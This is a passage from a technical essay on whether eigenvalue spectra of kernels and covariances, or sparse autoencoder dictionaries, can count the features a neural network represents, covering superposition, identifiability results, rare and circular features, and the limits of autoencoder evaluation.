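It is less clear that the Jacobian was necessary. The last layer's per-class kernel is just an activation kernel, and Lin's formulas show that the kernel for the preceding weight matrix is an activation kernel multiplied by a constant. Both spectra can therefore be computed from the activations alone, without subtracting their mean. This makes the mean activation a natural explanation for the fifth direction, which could be tested by subtracting the mean.

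Lin trained four more transformers with different seeds, and these generally did not develop sharp gaps. They used between two and four key frequencies and reached test accuracies between 67% and 100%. Their leading directions still overlapped mostly with waves at the right frequencies, although the overlap varied from 7.34 out of 8 in one layer to 2.30 out of 6 in another. Lin used the known number of key frequencies to decide how many directions to examine. The results therefore support the claim that leading directions contain learned features, but not that a gap reveals how many there are.

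Lin suspects that the additional runs had not finished converging, but does not establish when sharp gaps appear. Longer training might produce them. So far, the only evidence for the count in transformers is one run that Lin describes as having clear spectral separation.

### Gemma and a number fixed in advance

The latest version also applies the method to Gemma-3-270M, a 270-million-parameter language model. Lin computed leading eNTK directions on passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared them with automatically generated grammatical labels, such as whether the next word is a noun or a past-tense verb. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations, and both methods were limited to 25 directions per layer.

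For each label, Lin reports how well the best direction separates passages with the label from passages without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the first of three repetitions with newly drawn passages, the best eNTK direction scored 0.97 for nouns and the best PCA direction scored 0.93. For infinitives, the scores were 0.98 and 0.89. Over the three repetitions, the eNTK did better in 36 of 41 comparisons, by about 0.03 on average.

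Choosing the best of many directions raises each score. Lin kept labels with as few as 30 examples, and for a label that rare, the best of several hundred random directions would score about 0.67. All the eNTK scores were above 0.75, so chance alone does not explain them. The PCA scores were chosen from the same number of directions.

This makes the eNTK a promising way to look for features in a language model. It doesn't show whether the eNTK can count them, because Lin chose 25 in advance instead of finding it from a drop in the eigenvalues. Grammatical labels also cover only a small part of what such a model might represent, so nobody could check a total against them.

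### Controls that would separate the explanations

A test should use a network whose number of outputs differs from its number of features. In the toy model, the simplest check is to compute the kernel on only some of the outputs, which needs no new training. If the second drop changes with the number of outputs, as in the calculation above, it does not count features. A stronger test would train a network to produce 80 different mixtures of 50 features. In modular addition, one could group the 29 answers into five classes, so that the number of outputs no longer matches the number of waves in a + b.

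Each spectrum also needs a comparison with the same network before training and with a copy trained on random labels. Mehendale and Chopra (2026) show why in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. They trained a network of the same type as Lin's, with p = 97 and 128 hidden neurons, and counted how many leading directions of its first weight matrix it needed to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. After grokking, it needed about 122 of the 128. An untrained network needed about 116, and networks trained on random labels needed 123, so the count does not by itself measure the learned solution.

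Their count also depended on the criterion. The same network needed only 65 directions to keep 99% of its test accuracy, down from about 119 shortly before grokking. Mehendale and Chopra attribute this fall to the growing margin between the scores of the correct answer and the runner-up. With a larger margin, one can remove more directions before any answer changes, even though the outputs still depend on those directions. Basing the count on a drop in the eigenvalue list avoids this problem, but the rule for choosing the drop can also affect the count.

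The person who counts the features should not already know the answer. Lin acknowledges that the toy-model comparisons were made after the fact, against known features. Lin also tried one way to interpret directions without a list of known features. Lin started with a random input to the addition network and repeatedly adjusted it to increase its score on one kernel direction. For a direction that matched a wave of frequency m in b, the adjusted input had m peaks. The demonstration is useful, but the directions came from the sorting procedure, which had already used the order of the numbers.

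The transformers would suit a blind test because their number of key frequencies varies from seed to seed. One researcher could train several dozen to convergence, and another could predict the number of frequencies in each, using only the eigenvalues and a counting rule fixed beforehand. If Lin's main run is typical, a network with f key frequencies should have its first drop after 2f + 1 eigenvalues. Runs without a clear drop would have to count as failures, since leaving them out would make the method look more reliable than it is.

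## What happens when features overlap, are rare or span several dimensions?

Most of the small networks with known features had enough dimensions for all the features they represented, but language models may not. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, and the covariance no longer determines the number of features, even with unlimited data and no noise.

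### The rank limit

In matrix form, the activations are x = Wf, where f lists the k feature values and the columns of the d-by-k matrix W are the feature directions. Their covariance is therefore

C = W Cov(f) Wᵀ

where Cov(f) is the k-by-k covariance of the feature values. Multiplying any vector by C gives a weighted sum of the columns of W. These columns lie in a d-dimensional space, so C has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, whether k is ten or ten million. The number of nonzero eigenvalues also can't exceed the rank of Cov(f), which matters when features are correlated.

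We can go further and show that the covariance sets no upper limit on k. Suppose C has r nonzero eigenvalues. Write it as C = RRᵀ, where R has r columns, and choose any r-by-k matrix Q whose rows are orthogonal unit vectors. Then W = RQ satisfies

WWᵀ = RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ = C

so k uncorrelated features of variance 1, along the columns of RQ, produce exactly the covariance C. Such a Q exists for every k from r upwards. If each feature has one direction, the covariance therefore shows that there are at least r features and nothing more.

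### Five features in a plane

Suppose five uncorrelated features, each with variance v, point toward the corners of a regular pentagon, with unit directions at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288° in a plane. The squared cosines of these angles add up to 2.5, as do the squared sines, and the products of cosine and sine sum to zero. The covariance is therefore 2.5v times the identity matrix, so both eigenvalues are 2.5v. Two features at right angles with variance 2.5v each, or a hundred evenly spaced features with variance 0.05v each, would have exactly the same covariance.

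Training can produce this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were rarely zero, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged roughly as a pentagon.

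If the feature values are independent and normally distributed, the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution of the activations, so no analysis of recorded activations could distinguish five features from two.

### What can settle the number

Sparse features are easier to count. If each of the five features is zero 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 80% of the samples with any activity have only one active feature. Without noise, these single-feature samples lie exactly on five rays from the origin, which would be visible in a plot. Two features at right angles would give two rays if their values were never negative.

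If the features are independent and none is normally distributed, the distribution of the activations determines all their directions, up to order and scale, as long as no two lie on the same line. With two or more normally distributed features, some directions can't be determined, because mixing two such features can produce another pair of independent normal variables. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) builds on this earlier theorem and settles the case of exactly one normally distributed feature. For typical directions, all of them can be determined when k is at most d(d − 1)/2, but not when k exceeds that number by more than one. When k exceeds it by exactly one, the answer depends on d and sometimes on the directions. The directions of the features that aren't normally distributed remain unique in every case, even with normally distributed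 noise.

These theorems assume that the whole distribution is known. A practical method has to estimate particular statistics, and a common choice is the fourth cumulant. For a variable with mean zero, this is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance. It is zero for a normal distribution and usually positive for sparse features. If the features are independent with fourth cumulants κ₁, …, κₖ, the fourth cumulant of the activations along a unit direction u is

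κ₁(u·w₁)⁴ + … + κₖ(u·wₖ)⁴

One can arrange the fourth cumulants of all combinations of coordinates in a matrix with one row for each pair of coordinates. This matrix has k nonzero eigenvalues if every κᵢ is nonzero and the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ are linearly independent. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) makes the same independence assumption and notes that this limits k to d(d + 1)/2. For a layer of 1,000 dimensions the limit is 500,500, so an eigenvalue gap could in principle count far more features than dimensions. But the matrix would have about 500,000 distinct rows, and estimating it accurately would take a very large amount of data.

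The pentagon's five features exceed the limit, which is three for d = 2, and their fourth-cumulant matrix has only three nonzero eigenvalues. Three features at 120° to one another would match the pentagon in every statistic up to the fourth order if their values were symmetric around zero, with 5/3 times the variance and fourth cumulant of the pentagon's features. The fifth-order statistics differ if the pentagon's features are skewed, as sparse nonnegative ones are. The five directions are identifiable by the theorem, but the popular fourth-order methods would not find them.

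Sparsity can also guarantee unique feature directions, without requiring independent features. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) assumes that at most s features are active in any sample and that no two different combinations of s or fewer features give the same activations. The second assumption requires every set of 2s directions to be linearly independent, so s can be at most d/2. Given s + 1 random samples from every set of s features, the directions are unique with probability one, again up to order and scale.

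For the pentagon with one active feature at a time, ten samples are enough. For 1,000 features with five active at a time, the sufficient number is about 50 trillion. Fewer may be enough, but the proof assumes that there is no noise.

The theorem compares only dictionaries (sets of directions) of the same size, but it also rules out smaller ones, because padding a smaller dictionary with zeros would contradict the uniqueness. It doesn't rule out larger ones. For example, adding a direction for "cat plus car" and using it whenever both features are active would make the description of those samples sparser. The theorem therefore supports a count only if we prefer the smallest dictionary that explains the data with at most s active features. A given training method also may not find that dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis in which even the best solution for a sparse autoencoder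 recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions.

### Why a kernel can have more eigenvalues

The activation kernel XXᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX, so it also has at most d. Other kernels over n inputs can have up to n nonzero eigenvalues. The eNTK can have one for every combination of input and output, if the network has enough parameters.

The pentagon again makes a good test. Take five inputs, each with a different feature active at value 1, and compare two kernels.

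| Kernel | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| x·x′ | 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| (1 + x·x′)² | 7.5, 5, 5, 1.25, 1.25 |

The second kernel has five nonzero eigenvalues, which is the right number, but this count depends on the kernel's functions and the choice of inputs. The kernel compares inputs using six functions of the two coordinates: a constant, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. If the feature values vary and several features can be active together, it has six nonzero eigenvalues. It also has six when there are only two features, normally distributed and at right angles.

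The functions behind the eNTK come from the network's own derivatives, so they are more closely related to what the network computes, which is a reason to study its eigenvectors. But this doesn't make the number of eigenvalues a count of features, as the drop at 50 in Lin's toy model showed. A kernel removes the upper limit of d, but we still need a separate argument that each extra eigenvalue corresponds to a feature.

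### Rare features

A feature that is seldom active can be practically invisible even if its direction is at right angles to all the others. Suppose a layer has d = 4,096 dimensions and noise of variance 1 in every direction, and a feature shifts the activations by 10 along its direction whenever it is active. If it is active on a fraction p of tokens, it adds a variance of h = 100p(1 − p). By the detection threshold, it needs more than d/h² independent samples to produce an outlier eigenvalue.

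| Active on one token in | Added variance | Samples needed | Times active in those samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 4,200 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 410,000 | 410 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 41 million | 4,100 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 4.1 billion | 41,000 |

Each tenfold drop in frequency requires a hundred times as many samples. Real tokens are not independent, so the number of recorded tokens would have to be larger still.

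When the feature in the last row is active, it shifts the activations by ten times the standard deviation of the noise along its direction, so anyone who knew the direction could recognise the feature on a single token. Someone who knew what the feature represents could estimate the direction by averaging the activations over tokens where it is active. Averaging over 41 such tokens reduces the length of the noise from about 64 to about 10, the same as the length of the shift, and gives the average a squared overlap of about 0.5 with the true direction. Those 41 tokens would turn up in about 4.1 million, a thousandth of the number needed to find the direction from the covariance.

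Rare features also show up more strongly in higher-order statistics than in the variance. This feature adds only 0.001 to the variance along its direction, but about 0.1 to the fourth cumulant, which would otherwise be zero. However, the direction is hard to find in 4,096 dimensions if it isn't already known.

If many rare features overlap, more data won't reveal them in the covariance. Suppose the layer has 100,000 uncorrelated features like the last one, with random directions. Together they add about 0.024 to the variance in every direction, and the population eigenvalues form a continuous band from about 1.016 to 1.035. The features leave no dimension empty, so there is no floor to compare these eigenvalues with.

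Bereska and colleagues proposed a count that can exceed d. They train a sparse autoencoder, calculate each learned feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and take the exponential of the entropy,

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Five features with equal shares give F = 5, even if they occupy only two dimensions. In toy models, F had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference measure of superposition. But F is an effective number, so rare features barely affect it. If we add five more features that are each a hundredth as active as the first five, F rises only from 5 to about 5.3.

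### One feature that takes two dimensions

So far each feature has had one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) allows a feature to have several coordinates. The paper calls such a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two were independent. A feature that no rotation and shift can split this way is irreducible and counts as one feature.

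The main example of a feature that spans several dimensions is a circle. If the seven days of the week are equally common and lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius r, the variance is r²/2 along each axis and the covariance between the axes is zero. The two eigenvalues are therefore equal, as they would be for two separate features. The coordinates depend on each other, because their squares always add up to r², but the covariance doesn't show this.

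Engels and colleagues looked for multidimensional features by grouping similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components of its group, because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active. Counting the eigenvalues above a gap could therefore count one feature as three.

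The researchers also tested whether models use the circles. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. On 144 similar prompts about months, they answered 143 and 125 correctly. The researchers replaced a day's position on the circle with that of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, which is good evidence that the models use the plane containing the circle for this task. GPT-2 has the circles too, but answered only 8 of the 49 day prompts correctly.

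It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret. They suggest that few may exist, that most may have more than two dimensions, or that their search may have missed them.

### Many features that share a few directions

Correlated features cause the opposite error. Suppose a layer represents the twelve months as twelve features of variance 1, all at right angles. 90% of each feature's variance follows the annual cycle, so neighbouring months tend to occur together, and the other 10% is independent. Two of the eigenvalues are then 5.5 and the other ten are 0.1. With noise of variance 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, the ten small eigenvalues need more than 100,000 inputs to stand out. With fewer, a researcher would count two features instead of twelve, even though the layer has far more dimensions than features and no feature directions overlap.

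Two equal eigenvalues above the noise can therefore have very different causes.

| What the layer represents | Number of features | Evidence that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent features | 2 | some rotation makes the coordinates independent |
| Five sparse features in a pentagon | 5 | many activations lie along five rays |
| One circular feature | 1 | activations lie on a circle, and moving along it changes the answer |
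| Twelve features with a shared cycle | 12 | ten weaker directions appear with more data |

Trained networks can strengthen the sharing by changing the directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues studied this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), using 10,000 features taken from real text. Each feature records whether a particular word occurs in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. They trained autoencoders to compress these features into a narrower layer and reconstruct them, using the same ReLU design as the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

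Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between features can help a network, although the standard account of superposition treats it as interference that the network has to filter out. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, overlapping directions let each word help reconstruct the other. The months formed a circle in the first two principal components of their learned directions, matching the correlations in the text. A linear decoder recovered the months, explaining 98% of the variance (R² = 0.98), although no two of their directions were at right angles.

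Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours projecting all k features onto the strongest d directions of the data. This requires squared weights that add up to only d, while storing each feature separately and filtering the interference requires a total of about k. With 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, the second total is more than twelve times the first.

In a model of width 800, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition at an R² threshold of 0.5, meaning that their directions overlap but a linear decoder can recover them. Only a nonlinear decoder could recover another 4,073 words. By this criterion, the layer represents at least 4,595 known features, but its covariance has at most 800 nonzero eigenvalues.

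The exact number depends on what we mean by representing a word. The model reconstructed "Beatles" with an R² above 0.5 in real passages, but barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the validation passages that contained the word, the other words improved its reconstruction. We could say that the layer represents "Beatles", or that it represents a topic from which the decoder can predict the word.

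Prieto and colleagues also disagree, at least implicitly, with Engels and colleagues about circles. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that record whether something is present from features that record a value, such as a coordinate. In networks trained on modular addition, they count the sine and cosine of an angle as two value features, whereas Engels and colleagues would count an irreducible circle as one feature. The eigenvalues give the right number of dimensions here, and the disagreement is only about whether to call those two dimensions one feature or two.

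### How many features fit

The covariance can't count overlapping features, and how many a layer could hold depends on how the next layer decodes them. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features in one dimension, x = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Estimating f₁ as the positive part of x and f₂ as the positive part of −x is correct unless both features are active. For p = 0.01, this explains about 99% of each feature's variance, whereas the best linear decoder explains 50% for any p.

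In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied the general case, in which a decoder must recover every feature to within an error ε for every combination of at most s active features with values between −1 and 1. Older results on compressed sensing show that a width of order s log(k/s) is enough for a nonlinear decoder. For a linear decoder, Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order s² log k is enough and that at least order (s²/log s) log(k/s) is necessary, provided k is large enough relative to s. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear decoder changes the lower bound only slightly.

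The sufficient width comes from random directions. If no two unit directions have an inner product above ε/s, then s active features together disturb any reading by at most ε. Garg and colleagues' calculation implies that k such directions exist when

d ≥ 4s² ln k / ε²

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.5, the formula guarantees room for about 8.9 million features if at most four are active at once (s = 4), but only about 28,000 if s = 5. At s = 10, it guarantees fewer features than dimensions, so it is no help. More features may fit than the formula guarantees, but the number that fit does depend on s, because the lower bound also grows almost as s².

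This kind of capacity is the number of features that some choice of directions could accommodate. A trained network may represent far fewer, and two layers of the same width have the same capacity even if one represents ten features and the other ten thousand. The measure that Shi and colleagues call feature capacity is calculated for each feature. It divides the square of a direction's inner product with itself by the sum of its squared inner products with all the directions, including itself. Adding up these values doesn't count the features either. Each of the five features in the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5, so the total is 2, which is again the number of dimensions.

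A layer can also hold more features than the formula guarantees. For the text autoencoder's width of 800 and ε = 0.5, the formula covers 4,595 features only if at most two are active at once, but a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs contains many more than two words. The autoencoder still works because it only has to be accurate on average, for combinations of words that actually occur, and it can use the correlations between words.

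## What would show that a method has found all of a model's features?

The most ambitious attempts to list a language model's features use sparse autoencoders instead of eigenvalues. An autoencoder's dictionary can have far more entries than the layer has dimensions, so the rank limit on an eigenvalue count does not apply to it. But researchers have found many reasons why even a long list of entries may miss some features, and why its length may not equal the number of features. The same reasons apply to any method that is said to have found every feature.

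### What researchers have claimed

The groups that trained the largest dictionaries did not claim to have found every feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Shi and colleagues, Templeton's group expected to be orders of magnitude short of the model's full set of features. Templeton's group also thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

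In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a 16-million-entry autoencoder on one layer of GPT-4. They wrote that autoencoders need to be very large to recover all relevant features, but they were describing the goal there and didn't claim to have reached it.

Later papers also leave the total number of features unknown. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, say the autoencoders trained on language models are "almost certainly narrower" than the number of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a definite set of features exists, but write that its size is unknown and probably very large. Lin makes no claim about the total in the eigenvalue work on Gemma.

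### Dictionary size is a setting

A researcher chooses the number of entries before training starts and, in the method of Gao and colleagues, also chooses how many can be active on each token. The figure of 16 million therefore describes the autoencoder, not GPT-4.

Counting only the entries in use gives a number that depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained. Both groups call an entry dead if it stays inactive over 10 million tokens. By this test, 65% of the entries in the largest Claude dictionary were dead, which leaves about 12 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries could die without preventive measures, but they reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder by changing the starting weights and adding a term to the training loss. The test can also misclassify rare features, because an entry that is active once per 10 million tokens on average has a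 37% chance of staying inactive throughout the sample.

A larger dictionary can also score better without finding more features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two entries. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active entry per token, but we would learn nothing from it about the structure of the activations.

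In real models, an entry in a small dictionary often splits into several more specific entries in a larger one. Some of these may be combinations of simpler parts. Leask and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. It had only 2,304 entries, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the directions' variance. It isn't clear whether 49,152 or 2,304 is the better count of GPT-2's features, or whether either is close.

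The features a dictionary learns also depend on the random seed. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 entries from different seeds, and 94% of the entries in the first matched an entry in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46°. If the matches are one to one, the two runs share about 2,890 entries and have about 3,260 distinct ones between them. Agreement also varies with the training objective. Another study that the survey covers found that dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's outputs learned different features from different seeds.

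### The best evidence that there is something to count

Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for much of this variation. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M, and that a sparse decoder can recover the feature values. They prove that if the inputs cover every combination of K features richly enough, no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer than K active entries. A dictionary with fewer than M entries would sometimes need at least 2K active entries. Their result also covers larger dictionaries, which Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not.

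According to a second theorem, dictionaries that are too small should recover the features most prevalent in the training data, given a suitable sparsity setting. Each increase in size should add less prevalent features, so those found by a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

The researchers tested this on two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in dictionaries of all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while the overlap for principal components was mostly 0% and never above 15%. In some hierarchies, a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and reappeared at even larger sizes, as the theory predicts.

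These results make it much more plausible that some features belong to the model and not just to the autoencoder, but they don't show how many features the model has. The theory predicts that the list of stable features keeps growing with the dictionary until it reaches M, the total number of features, which nobody knows. Real text also doesn't contain every combination of K features, so the uniqueness theorem applies approximately at best.

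### The error that remains

If a dictionary contained every feature, and the activations were sums of features plus a little noise, the reconstruction error should fall to the level of the noise. It seems to level off much higher. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders fits substantially better with a constant term, which does not shrink as the autoencoder grows. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The two published formulas give the following shares of unexplained variance.

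| Dictionary size | GPT-4, 32 active entries | Gemma 2 9B, about 60 active entries |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 51% | 31% |
| 1 million | 36% | 22% |
| 16 million | 30% | 20% (extrapolated) |
| Unlimited | 20% | 19% |

The last row can't be literally true, because an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct perfectly. The constant is better read as a sign that enlarging dictionaries in the usual way has sharply diminishing returns.

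Engels and colleagues could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance of the remaining error vector with a linear function of the activation, depending on the autoencoder, so the error isn't simply noise. They infer that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Larger autoencoders also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. As dictionaries grew, a part of the error that no linear function could predict stayed about the same size. New autoencoders trained on that part did worse than those trained on the predictable part. It may contain something other than sparse features, in which case adding more dictionary entries of the usual kind would not account for it.

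### When entries and features come apart

Work from 2025 and 2026 identifies several ways in which a dictionary can have plenty of entries and still miss features.

The first involves features that span several dimensions. An autoencoder can cover a circle with two entries or with dozens, each active on a short arc, and the finer covering can reduce the training loss slightly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, calculated how this affects the number of features found. They suppose that the dictionary has N entries in total, that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1 + α), and that its loss falls as m^−β when m entries cover it.

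1. At the optimum, moving one entry from one feature to another cannot reduce the total loss. This makes the number of entries on the i-th feature proportional to i^−(1 + α)/(1 + β).
2. If α is greater than β, these numbers fall so fast that the few most common features take a fixed share of all the entries, however large N is.
3. The i-th feature gets at least one entry only if i is below about N^(1 + β)/(1 + α), which is therefore the number of features found.

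With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary a hundred times larger would find only about 32 times as many features. In one simulation, a single multidimensional feature took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features. It is not known whether this happens in real models. When the simulated features also varied in strength, as many real ones may, extra entries soon stopped helping and the autoencoders did not cover those features as finely.

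Correlated features cause a different error. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a single dictionary entry on two features at right angles, where the second occurred only with the first. The entry's direction became a mixture of the two, with about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, because this reduced the reconstruction error. Someone inspecting the dictionary would find one feature, slightly distorted, and no sign of a second.

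To test for such mixing in real models, they also added 64 entries to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old entries moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. If the old entries contained parts of missing features, the further training should remove those parts. Every autoencoder they tested showed some movement, including the largest, which had 65,536 entries. This is good evidence that the autoencoders were missing features. An absence of movement would not be good evidence that an autoencoder had found them all, because when the two features in the simple example were independent, the entry learned the first one correctly and contained no trace of the missing one.

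A poor sparsity setting can also make every entry in the dictionary wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder set to 11 active entries learned the features exactly. One set to five learned only mixtures of features, yet its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. A researcher who chose between these two dictionaries by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active entries.

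An autoencoder with the right settings can still miss most of the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and gave each of four types of autoencoder exactly 3,200 entries and the correct average number of active ones. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the types recovered 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so this reconstruction score could not distinguish an autoencoder that had found about 250 features from one that had found nearly 1,400.

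### Random networks and nearly frozen directions

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well short descriptions of its entries predict when those entries are active. A language model usually writes and checks the descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for the random copies were similar to those for the trained models. When they replaced the input vectors with fresh noise for every token, the scores fell to about chance.

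The random copies have learned nothing, but they preserve each token's identity, and an entry active on one particular word is easy to describe. However, a further measurement showed that entries in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random copies still responded to only one or a few.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and restricted what the autoencoder could learn instead. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. In another, they let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry.

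| Test | Frozen or nearly frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Descriptions predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Single entries detect known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Edits change the intended fact only | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A rough calculation shows how restrictive the second version is. The dictionary had 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions. If they start out uniformly random, the closest one to any given feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09, and moving it as far as the rule allows could raise that to at most about 0.67. Most features would therefore have no close match in the dictionary, even by the lenient standard of 0.7, but the dictionary would still get good scores.

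Trained dictionaries can still be useful. Shi and colleagues note that the other parts of the restricted autoencoders did learn, and that trained dictionaries had a clearer advantage when several entries could be combined to detect a concept. A frozen dictionary also did much worse on a test of whether a few edits could control a known circuit in the model. The results show that the common scores are weak evidence that the directions are right, and even weaker evidence that the list is complete.

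### Where an eigenvalue count stands

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale. The last column of the table applies this scale to a count of eigenvalues above a noise baseline.

| Level | What the evidence must show | What an eigenvalue count provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them | nothing, until someone matches a direction to a property |
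| 2. Accessibility | a stated type of decoder recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy | nothing, without the same match |
| 3. Identification | the data determine the feature's own direction | the space that the strong features span, but not the directions within it |
| 4. Functional substitution | the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations | a reconstruction to test, made from the counted directions |
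| 5. Causal deployment | changing the feature changes behaviour in the claimed way | nothing |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | the explanation predicts the results of new interventions | nothing |

The count alone doesn't reach the first level, because it doesn't identify any feature. Lin's main transformer result reaches the second level for two key frequencies, but only because Lin compared the leading directions with known features.

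The same survey assesses fifty open questions from earlier research. Two of them directly concern counting all of a model's features, and the survey concludes that researchers need to reformulate both.

The number of features in a model could mean the number that a layer could represent, the number that a decoder can read at the same time, the number that a network can compute, the size of a dictionary, or an eigenvalue count. These five numbers can all differ.

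According to the survey, a test on activations alone cannot prove that a layer holds more features than dimensions, because the result depends on a list of features, an accuracy and a type of decoder, none of which the activations supply. The survey proposes fixing all three and then measuring the "packing degree", which is the largest number of overlapping features on the list that one decoder can read together, divided by the number of dimensions. The text autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues has a packing degree of at least 5.7, since at least 4,595 words fit into 800 dimensions at the chosen accuracy. This could be calculated because the researchers supplied the words as inputs. The survey found no such measurement for a trained network whose features have to be discovered.

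One decoder that reads enough features is sufficient to show that the packing degree exceeds 1, but showing that it doesn't requires ruling out every permitted decoder. Even then, the conclusion covers only the features on the list. Showing that a method has found all of a model's features is similarly difficult because one has to show that no others exist.

### The case for counting anyway

An incomplete count could still be useful as a lower bound. If r directions stand out from a correct baseline, it seems that the layer varies in at least r ways that the baseline doesn't explain, and that finding more features later won't change this. If no feature occupies more than m dimensions, there are also at least r/m features. The circles for days and months each occupy two dimensions, so m is at least 2, but nobody has established an upper limit for language models. The bound may also be far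 too low to be useful, for example when thousands of weak features produce no outliers.

A second use is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. The argument is that even if the count is wrong, the error should be similar at each checkpoint, so a change in the count should reflect a change in the network. In one encouraging example, a new block of eigenvalues appeared in Lin's addition network as it began to generalise.

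However, the error can change during training. For example, with background noise of variance 1 and four samples per dimension, the detection threshold is 0.5, so a feature that adds a variance of 0.9 produces an outlier. If further training doubles the noise variance, the threshold rises to 1 and the outlier disappears, although the feature itself hasn't changed. Comparisons between dictionaries have a related problem. Shi and colleagues report that one method for comparing two models found many features that seemed to exist in only one of them, and that changing the training objective made all of these disappear in one experiment. Comparing counts between two checkpoints therefore requires using the same inputs, sample size and counting rule for both, and checking that the background noise has not changed.

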